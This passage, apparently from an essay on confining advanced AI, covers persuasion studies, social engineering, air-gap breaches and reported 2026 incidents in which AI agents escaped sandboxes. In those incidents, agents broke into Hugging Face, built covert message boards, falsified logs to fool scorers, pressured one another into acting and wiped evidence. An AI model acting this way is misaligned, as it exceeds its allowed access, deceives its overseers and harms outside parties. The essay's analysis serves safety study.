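A confined AI could also try to change its operators' views gradually, without asking for anything. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something similar on 3,160 people. They built a chatbot and paid people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of normal use, they instructed one group's chatbot to argue quietly against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Another group used an unmodified chatbot throughout, then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their position.

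The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the hints shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. When it came up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The rarity of these hints doesn't fully explain the result, though, because people whose usual conversations gave the chatbot more openings heard its arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded.

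A boxed AI would find it easier to work hints into conversation. The chatbot had to wait for somebody to mention jobs or money, while an AI working on cancer could bring up its need for data or computing power every day without changing the subject. Velez and colleagues also kept their chatbot's instructions mild to avoid suspicion. So the experiment shows that occasional hints have little effect, but it can't rule out that constant ones would work.

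Users in the study noticed the hints slightly and became a little less willing to keep using the chatbot. They noticed the open persuasion about twelve times as strongly, yet it worked about ten times as well. Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade you is evidently not much of a defense. The operator of a boxed AI would know more than that, including why the AI might be dangerous, but none of these experiments shows how much the extra knowledge would help.

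### An average shift and a single release

Most participants had volunteered for an online study, had little to lose by changing their minds, and were free to do so. An operator has orders to refuse and colleagues to consult, and must consider that releasing the AI could be catastrophic. These differences suggest that the experiments overstate how much an AI could sway a trained operator.

In other ways, these experiments may understate how persuasive a boxed AI could be. The AIs could offer only arguments and information, with nothing valuable to trade. A promised cure is a bribe as well as an argument, and an experiment on opinions about UK policy can't measure how well a bribe works. Most of the conversations were also short, and no AI returned day after day to persuade someone who had already refused.

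*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the decision a boxed AI's operator would face. It involved 120 people, and one of its scenarios was a request for file access. An AI with a hidden aim got its way in 65% of cases, and warnings from a second model cut that to 30%.

Confidence helps people resist persuasion, but perhaps less than one would hope. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, every extra 10 points of initial confidence lowered the odds of successful persuasion by about 11%. The odds of changing an answer would therefore be a little over half as high for someone completely certain of it as for someone 50% confident. But those people were confident about physics and logic puzzles, which are known for surprising answers. An operator who refuses to release an AI is committed to a rule, and can keep to it without winning the argument.

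A simple model shows how an average shift might lead to releases. Suppose operators' willingness to release the AI follows a bell curve, only those above some threshold will do it, and one conversation raises everyone's willingness by 0.36 standard deviations, the effect of the open conversation about basic income.

| Chance of release per conversation without persuasion | With persuasion | At least one release in 1,000 conversations, without and with persuasion |
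|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | Nearly certain in both cases |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 63% and 96% |
| 1 in a million | About 6 in a million | 0.1% and 0.6% |

For a firm operator, the added risk per conversation is tiny, but the proportional increase is largest at the bottom of the table. If an operator would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance of releasing the AI in each conversation, persuasion of this strength would raise the total risk over 10,000 conversations from 1% to about 5%.

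The table is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether willingness to release an AI follows a bell curve, especially so far from the average, or whether a conversation moves the firmest operators as much as everyone else. The last column also treats the conversations as independent, which probably overstates the risk. But the model does show why a modest average effect in the experiments isn't enough to dismiss the danger, since the AI needs to succeed only once.

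### What speed limits and waiting periods might do

The experiments suggest two rules for a real box, although no one in them tried either rule on operators, so what follows is inference.

The first rule is to make the AI write short messages slowly. In the policy experiments, this cut the AI's persuasive effect by about 30%, from nearly 14 points to a little under 10. An operator would then face something about as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater, which is still hardly safe. The project would also have to limit total conversation, because if the number of claims persuades people, three slow conversations with 12 claims each would deliver about as many claims as one fast conversation.

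A strict word limit would hinder the work, because nobody can explain in 55 words how to manufacture a drug. The project could apply the limit only to messages that operators read, and send long technical documents to chemists who have no power to widen the AI's access. The AI might still persuade the chemists to lobby the operators, but it could not make a long argument to the operators directly.

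The second rule is to make operators wait between agreeing to a request and carrying it out. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 participants five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

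Making an operator wait a few days before acting would probably do little to weaken a confined AI's persuasion. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot argued for the benefits of social media, and about 60% of its initial effect on opinion remained three weeks later. If a confined AI's persuasion fades at a similar rate, the operator would still be mostly persuaded after the wait.

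A short wait is more promising if someone uses it to argue against the AI's request. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory corrected its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below its starting level. A laboratory could similarly have a colleague or a separate AI challenge every request, and keep the original AI from talking to the operator until the wait is over.

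The researchers knew that the AI had been misleading people and told them so in the correction. A laboratory would not have this advantage. If the cure is real, there may be no false claim to correct, and the colleague would have to argue about the AI's motives instead, which nobody can check.

Waiting also does harm if the offer is honest and the AI can't deliver the cure as text. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If the cure would have prevented all of those deaths, a ten-month wait for the persuasion to fade could lead to more than 8 million deaths, and a one-week wait with a good rebuttal could lead to about 190,000.

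## How people respond to medical promises and deceptive requests

Many sick people buy unproven treatments from clinics instead of waiting for trials to show that they work, and researchers have recorded what the clinics charge and some of the resulting harm. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that offers operators a cure in return for access, so these patients' decisions are some of the nearest evidence on how a promised cure affects people. Operators would also have to break a security rule, and researchers have run large field trials of how ordinary employees respond when someone tries to get them to break one.

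### Patients who pay for unproven treatments

The best-documented trade is in stem cells, which can develop into other kinds of cell and might one day repair damaged tissue. In *The American stem cell sell in 2021*, Turner (2021) counted 1,480 US businesses, with 2,754 clinics, advertising stem-cell treatments that had neither FDA approval nor convincing evidence that they worked. A 2016 count found 351 businesses and 570 clinics. Better searching explains part of the increase, but Turner thinks the market also grew substantially. Only 56 businesses published prices, with a median of $4,000 and a maximum of $28,000. Most patients pay the bill themselves.

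Some patients suffered serious injuries, and the FDA probably hears about only some of these injuries. *Multiorgan failure with fatal outcome after stem cell tourism* describes a patient who died after an unproven treatment and notes that it is hard to know what such clinics actually give people.

Nobody knows how many people buy these treatments. *Managing the potential and pitfalls during clinical translation*, from 2014, cites an estimate of thousands of patients a year worldwide. Even with 5,000 patients a year, the clinics on Turner's list would average fewer than two each, so the present number is probably much higher. The number of clinics is uncertain too. *A narrative review on the therapeutic potential of stem cells*, from 2025, puts it at 700 to 1,000 worldwide, well below Turner's count for the US alone, presumably because it uses a narrower definition.

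Nobody has counted the people who saw an advertisement and ignored it, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Thousands of people will evidently pay thousands of dollars for a poorly supported medical promise, but they could be a large or a tiny share of those who saw one advertised.

Most of these customers probably aren't dying, either. About 85% of the businesses offered to relieve pain, and only 9% claimed to treat neurological diseases, so a typical customer may have a bad knee. Clinics also market aggressively. *The Stem Cell Hard Sell* is a first-hand account of one of the meetings that clinics advertise as educational seminars and use to sign up customers.

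An operator should be harder to persuade than these customers. Buying a treatment breaks no rule, and the customer bears most of the risk. An operator who opened the box would be disobeying orders and endangering other people, and usually would not be ill. Much of this difference could disappear if the patient were the operator's child. Turner found 23 businesses that marketed treatments for children with conditions such as autism and cerebral palsy. Parents presumably make those decisions, and their position is much like that of the guard with the dying daughter, except that they are asked for money instead of access.

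### What a small chance is worth to a sick person

Early trials have few places and strict entry rules, and according to *Managing the potential and pitfalls during clinical translation*, many patients would rather risk an unproven treatment than wait. That can be a reasonable choice. Suppose a woman expects to live one more year. A treatment has a 2% chance of giving her 30 years and a chance *d* of killing her immediately, and otherwise it changes nothing. It raises her life expectancy if

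0.02 × 30 + (0.98 − *d*) × 1 > 1,

which is true whenever *d* is below 58%. Now suppose a healthy woman expects to live 30 more years, and the treatment has a 2% chance of adding one. For her, *d* would have to be below about 0.07%. Illness can therefore make someone accept a risk hundreds of times greater without any mistake in reasoning.

The sick woman's calculation depends on the 2% being real. An unproven treatment may have no chance of working, and a patient who can't check has to guess or take the seller's word. A boxed AI could name whatever figure it thought would persuade her.

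A project could take operators off duty when someone close to them becomes seriously ill. But it would have to ask about their families, and the operators most tempted by a cure would have the strongest reason to hide the illness.

### Trust in medical answers from an AI

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), later published in *NEJM AI*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how well ordinary people judge an AI's medical advice. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI's answers for accuracy. In three experiments with about 100 people each, participants then read a mix of doctors' replies, accurate AI answers and less accurate ones.

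Participants identified the source correctly about half the time, no better than chance. When they didn't know the source, they judged 81% of the doctors' replies valid, compared with 95% of the accurate AI answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust at 4.06 for the inaccurate answers and 3.85 for the doctors' replies, and their inclination to follow the advice at 3.85 and 3.68. The differences between the inaccurate answers and the doctors' replies could be due to chance, but participants didn't recognize the inaccurate answers as worse.

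"Inaccurate" is a little strong for some of these answers. An answer could fall into that group if one physician said it was accurate and the other three said "maybe". The participants were also only imagining that they were the patient. A real illness might make people check an answer more carefully, or make them want to believe it. People can also rate an AI's advice highly without acting on it, as Maier and colleagues found with charitable donations.

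Operators would know that they were dealing with an AI. In a small additional study, three physicians who knew which answers came from the AI rated them well below the doctors' replies, while six who didn't know rated the two about equally. With so few physicians, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some experts are wary of AI. Such wariness would make an operator harder to persuade, but it wouldn't help anyone tell a real cure from a false one, since the physicians seem to have marked answers down for their source rather than their quality.

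### A robot with cookies

The closest experiment to an offer in exchange for access may be *Piggybacking Robots*, in which Booth, Tompkin and colleagues put a robot outside a locked student dormitory at Harvard and had it ask passersby to let it in. Three of 16 people who were alone did so (19%), as did 10 of 14 groups (71%). When the robot appeared to be delivering cookies for a start-up, 76% of people who were alone let it in, according to Harvard's engineering school. Only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access to the building.

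The cookies may have worked more as an explanation than as a bribe, because making a delivery is an ordinary reason for a robot to enter a building. A promised cure could work as both, by offering the operator something to gain and giving the AI a respectable reason to need the internet.

The result for groups matters to any project that relies on having two people in the room, because the second person may add little protection if each can assume that the other has thought about the request. Separate approvals, given without discussion, would probably be safer.

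The students were on their way home and had no training as guards, and most probably saw no harm in opening a door. But seven of the eight people who identified the robot as a possible bomb threat helped it anyway.

### Strangers who ask for keys

Employees are also more compliant than they expect to be. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, an article from a British center for security research, describes experiments in which strangers visited office workers and asked for their electronic keys. Of those who had not been warned about such tricks, 59% handed them over. In another experiment, unknown callers persuaded 40% of unwarned employees to install software. In a survey of Dutch academics, only 3% said they would give up their keys and none said they would install the software. Several people who lost the AI-box game had been just as confident that they would resist.

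Warnings helped, and among employees who had been told how to recognize such tricks, 37% gave up their keys and 17% installed the software. But the benefit disappeared when more time passed between the warning and the attempt. The exact rates are uncertain because the samples were small. The telephone experiment involved only 48 employees, and *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, gives the rate for unwarned employees as 46%, not 40%.

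A laboratory could therefore brief its operators often, perhaps before every shift, instead of once when it hires them. According to CREST, repeating the same message can be counterproductive, so the briefings would need to vary.

The telephone experiment also relied on reciprocity, people's tendency to return a favor. The callers appeared to help employees by warning them of a danger to their computers, then asked them to do something. An AI that provided a working treatment before asking for a connection could benefit from the same tendency, and its favor would be genuine. An operator trained to spot tricks might find that harder to resist, because no trick would be visible until after the release.

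### Phishing trials on employees

The largest trials concern phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to open a link or reveal a password. Many employers send harmless imitations to their staff and record who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports a trial at a hospital system that randomly assigned staff to different kinds of training or to none. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a similar trial at a financial technology firm, and *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzes several years of tests at a university.

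| Workplace | Staff | Share who clicked, per message | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital system, 2023 | 19,789 | 1.8% to 30.8%, depending on the message | 1.7 percentage points fewer clicks |
| Financial technology firm, 2024–25 | 12,511 | 7.0% for easy messages, 15.0% for hard ones | None detectable |
| University, 2016–20 | 19,341 | 12.5% on average | Unclear, because everyone who clicked received it |

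At the hospital system, the choice of message mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about a password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Training did so little partly because staff hardly looked at it. More than half of the sessions that followed a click ended within 10 seconds. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), which reports a 15-month trial with more than 14,000 employees, found that this kind of training could even make people more susceptible to phishing.

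The hospital data also provide a check on the formula for repeated attempts. In the first month, 9.7% of staff clicked, and after eight months 56% had clicked at least once. Each person received about 7.5 messages, and the average click rate was about 13%. If clicks had been independent, about 64% would have clicked at least once. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk, as expected, but not by much. An AI that repeated the same offer would probably gain less from persistence than the hospital did, because the hospital kept changing its message.

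At the university, 20% of people who clicked on one test clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to stable differences between people, so a laboratory could use tests like these to choose its operators. Some risk would remain, since 9% of those who passed one test failed the next.

Clicking a link is a much smaller lapse than releasing an AI. Staff open links all day, often in a hurry, but an operator would rarely connect a cable to a confined machine without thinking about it. People in the university's tests were also more careful when more was at stake. Only 3% submitted their passwords or other credentials in the tests that measured this. The click rates are a better guide to how people respond to small requests that look like routine work, such as copying one more file onto a disk, than to an open request for release.

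Colleagues can provide some protection when training fails. Rozema and Davis grouped the firm's employees by message and training, and in 36% to 55% of these groups somebody reported the message before anyone clicked on it. Lain and colleagues found that reports from employees let a large company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. An operator working alone with the AI doesn't have this protection, but a laboratory could provide it by letting the whole team read the conversations and any member stop a request.

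These trials tested one-way mass emails. An AI can hold a conversation, which may make it more effective. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, people chatted with either a human or an AI that passed as human, and the partner eventually asked them to download an app. Of those who had talked to the AI, 46% complied, compared with 18% of those who had talked to a person. Unlike the operator of a boxed AI, the participants weren't employees with a rule to follow, and they didn't know during the chat that their partner was an AI. But they were good at identifying the AI when asked afterwards, which suggests that they had noticed something odd and trusted it anyway.

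### An insider who took the AI's side

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, acted on an AI's behalf although it had offered him nothing. While testing LaMDA, a conversational language model, for discriminatory language, he came to believe that it was sentient. In June 2022 he went public with his belief and published an edited conversation in which LaMDA called itself a person and described a fear of being turned off. He also invited a lawyer to represent it. Google put him on leave and fired him in July, saying that he had broken its employment and data security policies. Most scientists rejected his claim that LaMDA was sentient.

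Lemoine had several protections a project would want its operators to have: technical training, a job testing the system, and an employer that had reviewed his claim and told him the evidence was against it. LaMDA was also far less capable than current models, and there is no reason to think it was trying to recruit him. He was moved by concern for the AI itself, so screening out operators with sick relatives would not have excluded him.

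Lemoine didn't release LaMDA, and nobody knows whether he would have connected it to a network if he had been in charge of a sealed machine. One person's reaction also doesn't show how common such reactions are, and many other Google employees had used LaMDA without campaigning publicly for it. But even if only one operator in a thousand responded as Lemoine did, that would matter once many laboratories each had several operators.

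Google had time to respond because Lemoine worked through internal documents, a lawyer and the press. An operator who reached the same conclusion and could open a connection alone would not have to convince anyone else.

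## What has happened to real air gaps and AI sandboxes

Governments and companies have kept sensitive computers off every network for decades. Most known breaches began when somebody carried something across the air gap.

### Ordinary air gaps

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so somebody must have brought the worm in, probably on a USB drive and perhaps without knowing it. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop at an American base in the Middle East. The infection spread to the US military's classified networks, which the Pentagon spent about 14 months cleaning.

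In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed the 17 sets of malware then known to target air-gapped networks and found that all of them used USB drives. Plugging in a drive is routine work, so a person can breach an air gap this way without meaning to.

We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody publishes a count of air-gapped networks and organizations have no reason to announce that their air gaps held. The list of known breaches is probably incomplete too, since some go unnoticed. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, claims only that attackers can sometimes breach an air gap with ingenuity or a bit of help, and the record doesn't support a much stronger claim.

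Stuxnet also had an easier task than a boxed AI would have. It carried its instructions with it and could do its damage inside the plant without sending anything back. To affect the outside world, a boxed AI needs a person to take its output outside the box and then run or follow it, though people using the AI to find a cure will do this regularly.

### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

Headlines in 2026 called many different events escapes. Sourbut separates four kinds of rogue activity. Breaking in means getting into someone's computers without permission, and breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment meant to contain the AI. Full escape goes further; for example, an AI might run on computers its developer couldn't shut down. In insider infiltration, an AI would work against an organization from a trusted position within it. Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that AIs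 had already broken in and broken out, but full escape and infiltration were still hypothetical.

The sandboxes in OpenAI's tests were computers that the AI operated, while the model ran elsewhere on the company's machines. When an AI breaks out of a sandbox like this, its commands reach places they shouldn't, but the company can still stop it by shutting down the model.

*"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts headlines about AI escapes by cause. In some cases an AI exploited a flaw in its containment, and in others people had misconfigured the test. One of the four stories was a controlled study that Anthropic ran with a decoy.

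### The message from Anthropic's test model

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a test version of its Claude Mythos model had got out of a restricted environment and e-mailed the researcher running the test, who learned of the breakout from the message. The testers had told the model to try this, so its success is good evidence of what it could do but much weaker evidence of what it would do unasked. The model also posted details of its method on several public websites without being told to.

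### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents started looking for ways out during ordinary work. According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 8 an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open, and tried and failed to get online. Four days later another agent needed a protein database it couldn't reach. It asked other agents for the file in a note left on a service that OpenAI provided for installing software packages. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in the same service to reach the internet.

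The protein database makes this incident uncomfortably similar to the promised-cure scenario, in which an AI says it can't finish without more data. But the agent in the training run looked for another way to get the file instead of bargaining with anyone.

The most serious breach happened while OpenAI was testing hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories. In Sourbut's terms, they broke out of OpenAI's sandbox and then broke in somewhere else. By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, so this was not a full escape.

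OpenAI had several chances to act earlier:

| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know what the board meant |
| June 27 | An alert led staff to agents using the board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
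| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Staff took it offline, fixed the flaws they had found, and restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

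The on-call staff in June could have stopped the agents but decided not to. Their decision is easier to understand because suspicious activity looks normal in a hacking test. A tired operator could make this kind of mistake without hearing any argument from the AI.

OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That system wasn't running on these tests. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the June alert had come two weeks before the break-in.

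### What the agents were trying to do

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents posted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, far more than a person could have read as they arrived.

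These counts are estimates. The investigators mainly covered July 7 to 13 and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published, but they said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The agents were trying to raise their test scores, not to gain freedom. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set that none of its models had ever solved, though that set made up only 22% of the test. The agents had already worked out the answers to submit, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI put more weight on the explanation that they were looking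 up solutions online.

An AI can therefore break out of a box without wanting to leave it. A demanding goal and a missing resource can be enough, and a project that asks a confined AI to cure cancer may give it both. OpenAI's results also suggest that test conditions matter a great deal. When OpenAI later ran the hacking test with the instructions and software used for ordinary ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

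Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, again to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. People investigating what happened in a box rely on the same records, so even an AI that was only trying to deceive a computer program could mislead them.

Some precautions from the theoretical literature look weaker after this. Armstrong suggested putting the same question to several oracles that can't communicate, and OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents in this way. He also suggested resetting an oracle after each run. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, it wiped the message board, but agents had a new one within days. OpenAI had trained the agents' model while the first board was in use, and thinks that training may have reinforced the habit.

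Material that an AI leaves behind can remain after the AI is reset, and other models can use it. On July 19 agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to gain administrator access.

### What other laboratories found that summer

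After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. According to the security company Sophos, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest was in April, at least eleven weeks before Anthropic learned of it. After finding the incidents, Anthropic contacted the victims.

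These incidents were mainly break-ins. In *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, Simonnet writes that OpenAI's agents used an unknown flaw to get through a sandbox, whereas in two other cases people had left internet access open. Meta learned of its incident from a testing partner. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) adds that Google's Gemini attacked some websites.

Anthropic's review is unusual in reporting the total number of runs. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. At a rate of one in 47,000, a laboratory that did 10,000 similar runs would have about a 19% chance of at least one incident. The true rate could be higher if the review missed any incidents. It could also be very different for a laboratory that leaves fewer connections open or runs more capable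 models.

An escape rate per run can mislead because escapes can cluster. In July, OpenAI ran tests with tens of thousands of agents, and once a few found a way out, hundreds followed. For a given average rate, clustering means fewer but larger breaches.

Some people doubt that "rogue" is the right word. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said of the Anthropic case that the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". This is partly fair, because the testers had told the models to hack, and the models may have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. But confinement is supposed to work whether an AI misunderstands its instructions or defies them.

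The critic's point fits less well with an incident that OpenAI described in July, in a passage reproduced by the newsletter thezvi. A model working on a public programming benchmark was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got around its sandbox's restrictions to do so.

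In early August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed incidents in its own tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which agents had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) stressed that nobody had specifically authorized such actions. The newsletter mtslive, in *Look at Them, Dancing*, credits the AI Security Institute with noticing much sooner than OpenAI or Anthropic had.

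Failures can go unreported as well as successes. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers, leaving roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers published the evidence in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and some employees had known about it for weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. OpenAI then promised rules for disclosing such events.

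The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The published cases are a poor basis for estimating how often sandboxes fail, because they undercount failures by an unknown amount and only Anthropic's review includes the number of runs that stayed inside.

### The training run of September 20

OpenAI noticed its next breakout much faster. On September 20 an agent in a training run got through a gap in its sandbox's network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

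In August, OpenAI had introduced a rule that required responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that class, the response took five times as long as the rule allowed.

A fast AI can do a lot in two and a half hours. In July, OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level control over several groups of machines. The September agent escaped, but Stan doesn't report that it broke into any other systems. OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it wouldn't resume training the one that escaped.

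### Did an AI persuade anyone to let it out?

No published account of these incidents describes an AI persuading an operator to grant access. The AIs used technical flaws or connections that people had left open. The people involved made mistakes before and after the breakouts by misconfiguring tests, underrating warnings or responding slowly.

These cases provide little evidence of how well operators resist persuasion, because the AIs don't appear to have tried to persuade any. Most of the tests and training runs were automated, with no operator in the conversation.

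The closest thing to a request for access came from the agents attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI found that one agent had proposed politely e-mailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but had flagged this as possible social engineering and asked the other agents to consent or veto. Another agent told it not to write to a real person without explicit consent. The owner could have shared the data but not widened the agents' access to OpenAI's systems, so even a successful e-mail wouldn't have been a case of an operator letting an AI out of its box.

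Agents in the UK institute's tests did try to trick people into inserting malicious code into an open-source software project, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Those people were outsiders who presumably didn't know they were dealing with an AI under test, whereas an operator would know. Still, the attempts make it hard to argue that current AIs would never use social engineering unless explicitly told to.

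The clearest case of successful persuasion was between AIs. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't call for harming real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. A project that appointed an AI to guard another AI would have to worry about whether the guard could be persuaded in the same way.

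### Why these cases don't test an air gap

The package service inside OpenAI's sandbox had its own internet connection, so the sandbox was never an air gap. OpenAI allowed the connection because some work required new software. In Anthropic's incidents, the internet was reachable by mistake, and in September the sandbox relied on a filter to control what could pass.

A real air gap would have blocked the routes the agents used, because exploiting a flaw in a package service doesn't give an agent outside access if the service has no outside connection. Agents on the same isolated network could still have left one another notes. They would also still have lacked files they needed, and somebody would have had to decide which files to bring in.

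That person would do by hand what the package service did automatically. Nobody could carry nine messages a minute on disks, so an air gap slows transfers and gives people a chance to check what crosses. But the carrier can miss something hidden on a disk, as somebody may have done at Natanz, and the AI could also persuade the carrier to bring it one more file.

An air gap could therefore make persuasion a larger share of the remaining risk while making the total much smaller. Suppose, using invented figures, a sandboxed AI has a 2% chance each year of getting out by technical means and a 0.1% chance of persuading someone to help. Persuasion is then about 5% of the risk. If an air gap cuts the technical chance to 0.01% and leaves the chance of persuasion unchanged, the total falls from about 2.1% a year to 0.11%, and persuasion makes up about 91% of it. None of the incidents in 2026 provides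 a real figure for the chance of persuasion.

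## Confinement as a safety strategy: what it buys and what it costs

In October 2026, a month after an agent in a training run got online, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without access to the live internet. *OpenAI is locking its most advanced AI models offline* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that the models will practice on a simulated internet instead. OpenAI justified this confinement by citing current limits in alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure, according to *Rogue AI threat* (IANS, 2026). *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes the rule as covering training, so it doesn't keep the finished models offline.

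### What a developer gets from a box

Effective confinement restricts an AI whatever its aims, which matters because nobody can reliably tell what those aims are. It also helps when neither the AI nor its user means any harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a routine-looking task. One step sent login credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed it in 24 of 25 tries. Safeguards that look for suspicious intentions had none to detect, because the instructions came from a legitimate user. Blocking outside connections would still have stopped the theft.

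Confinement also limits the damage from a mistake. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an AI into the likelihood of a failure and the harm it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible harm grows with the AI's abilities and access. If failures become half as likely but each can do four times the harm, the expected harm doubles.

A third advantage is time. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks or months after a very capable system exists, because researchers can then run the real system under constraints instead of guessing from weaker ones. How much they learn depends on their tests. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each safety test 80% of the time, and an AI with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. If nothing else changed, the riskier AI would pass five tests in a row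 33% of the time and the safer one 59%, so five straight passes would do little to distinguish them.

Finally, a developer can combine a box with other measures. If 10% of AIs are misaligned and 10% of those get out, only 1% of all AIs are misaligned and escape. The real figure would probably be higher, because an AI capable enough to hide its aims during training is also likely to be better at getting out, but the combination is still stronger than either measure alone. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes hardware with separate chips and mechanical cut-offs, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compares to the containment structures of nuclear power plants.

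### Boxes weaken as capability grows

Vinge objected that a sufficiently capable AI would find a way out of confinement. Anthropic has seen a mild version of this. Its more capable models make fewer mistakes, but they are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down, and some have left a sandbox just to finish a task. So if a box held last year's model, that is weak evidence that it will hold this year's.

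I think the objection succeeds against any plan to keep a superintelligence in a box forever. 

This argument is much weaker against a plan to confine an AI for a year or two while people study it. Greater ability also helps more with some escape routes than others. It helps an AI find hidden flaws and persuade people, but it doesn't let the AI send data through a cable that doesn't exist.

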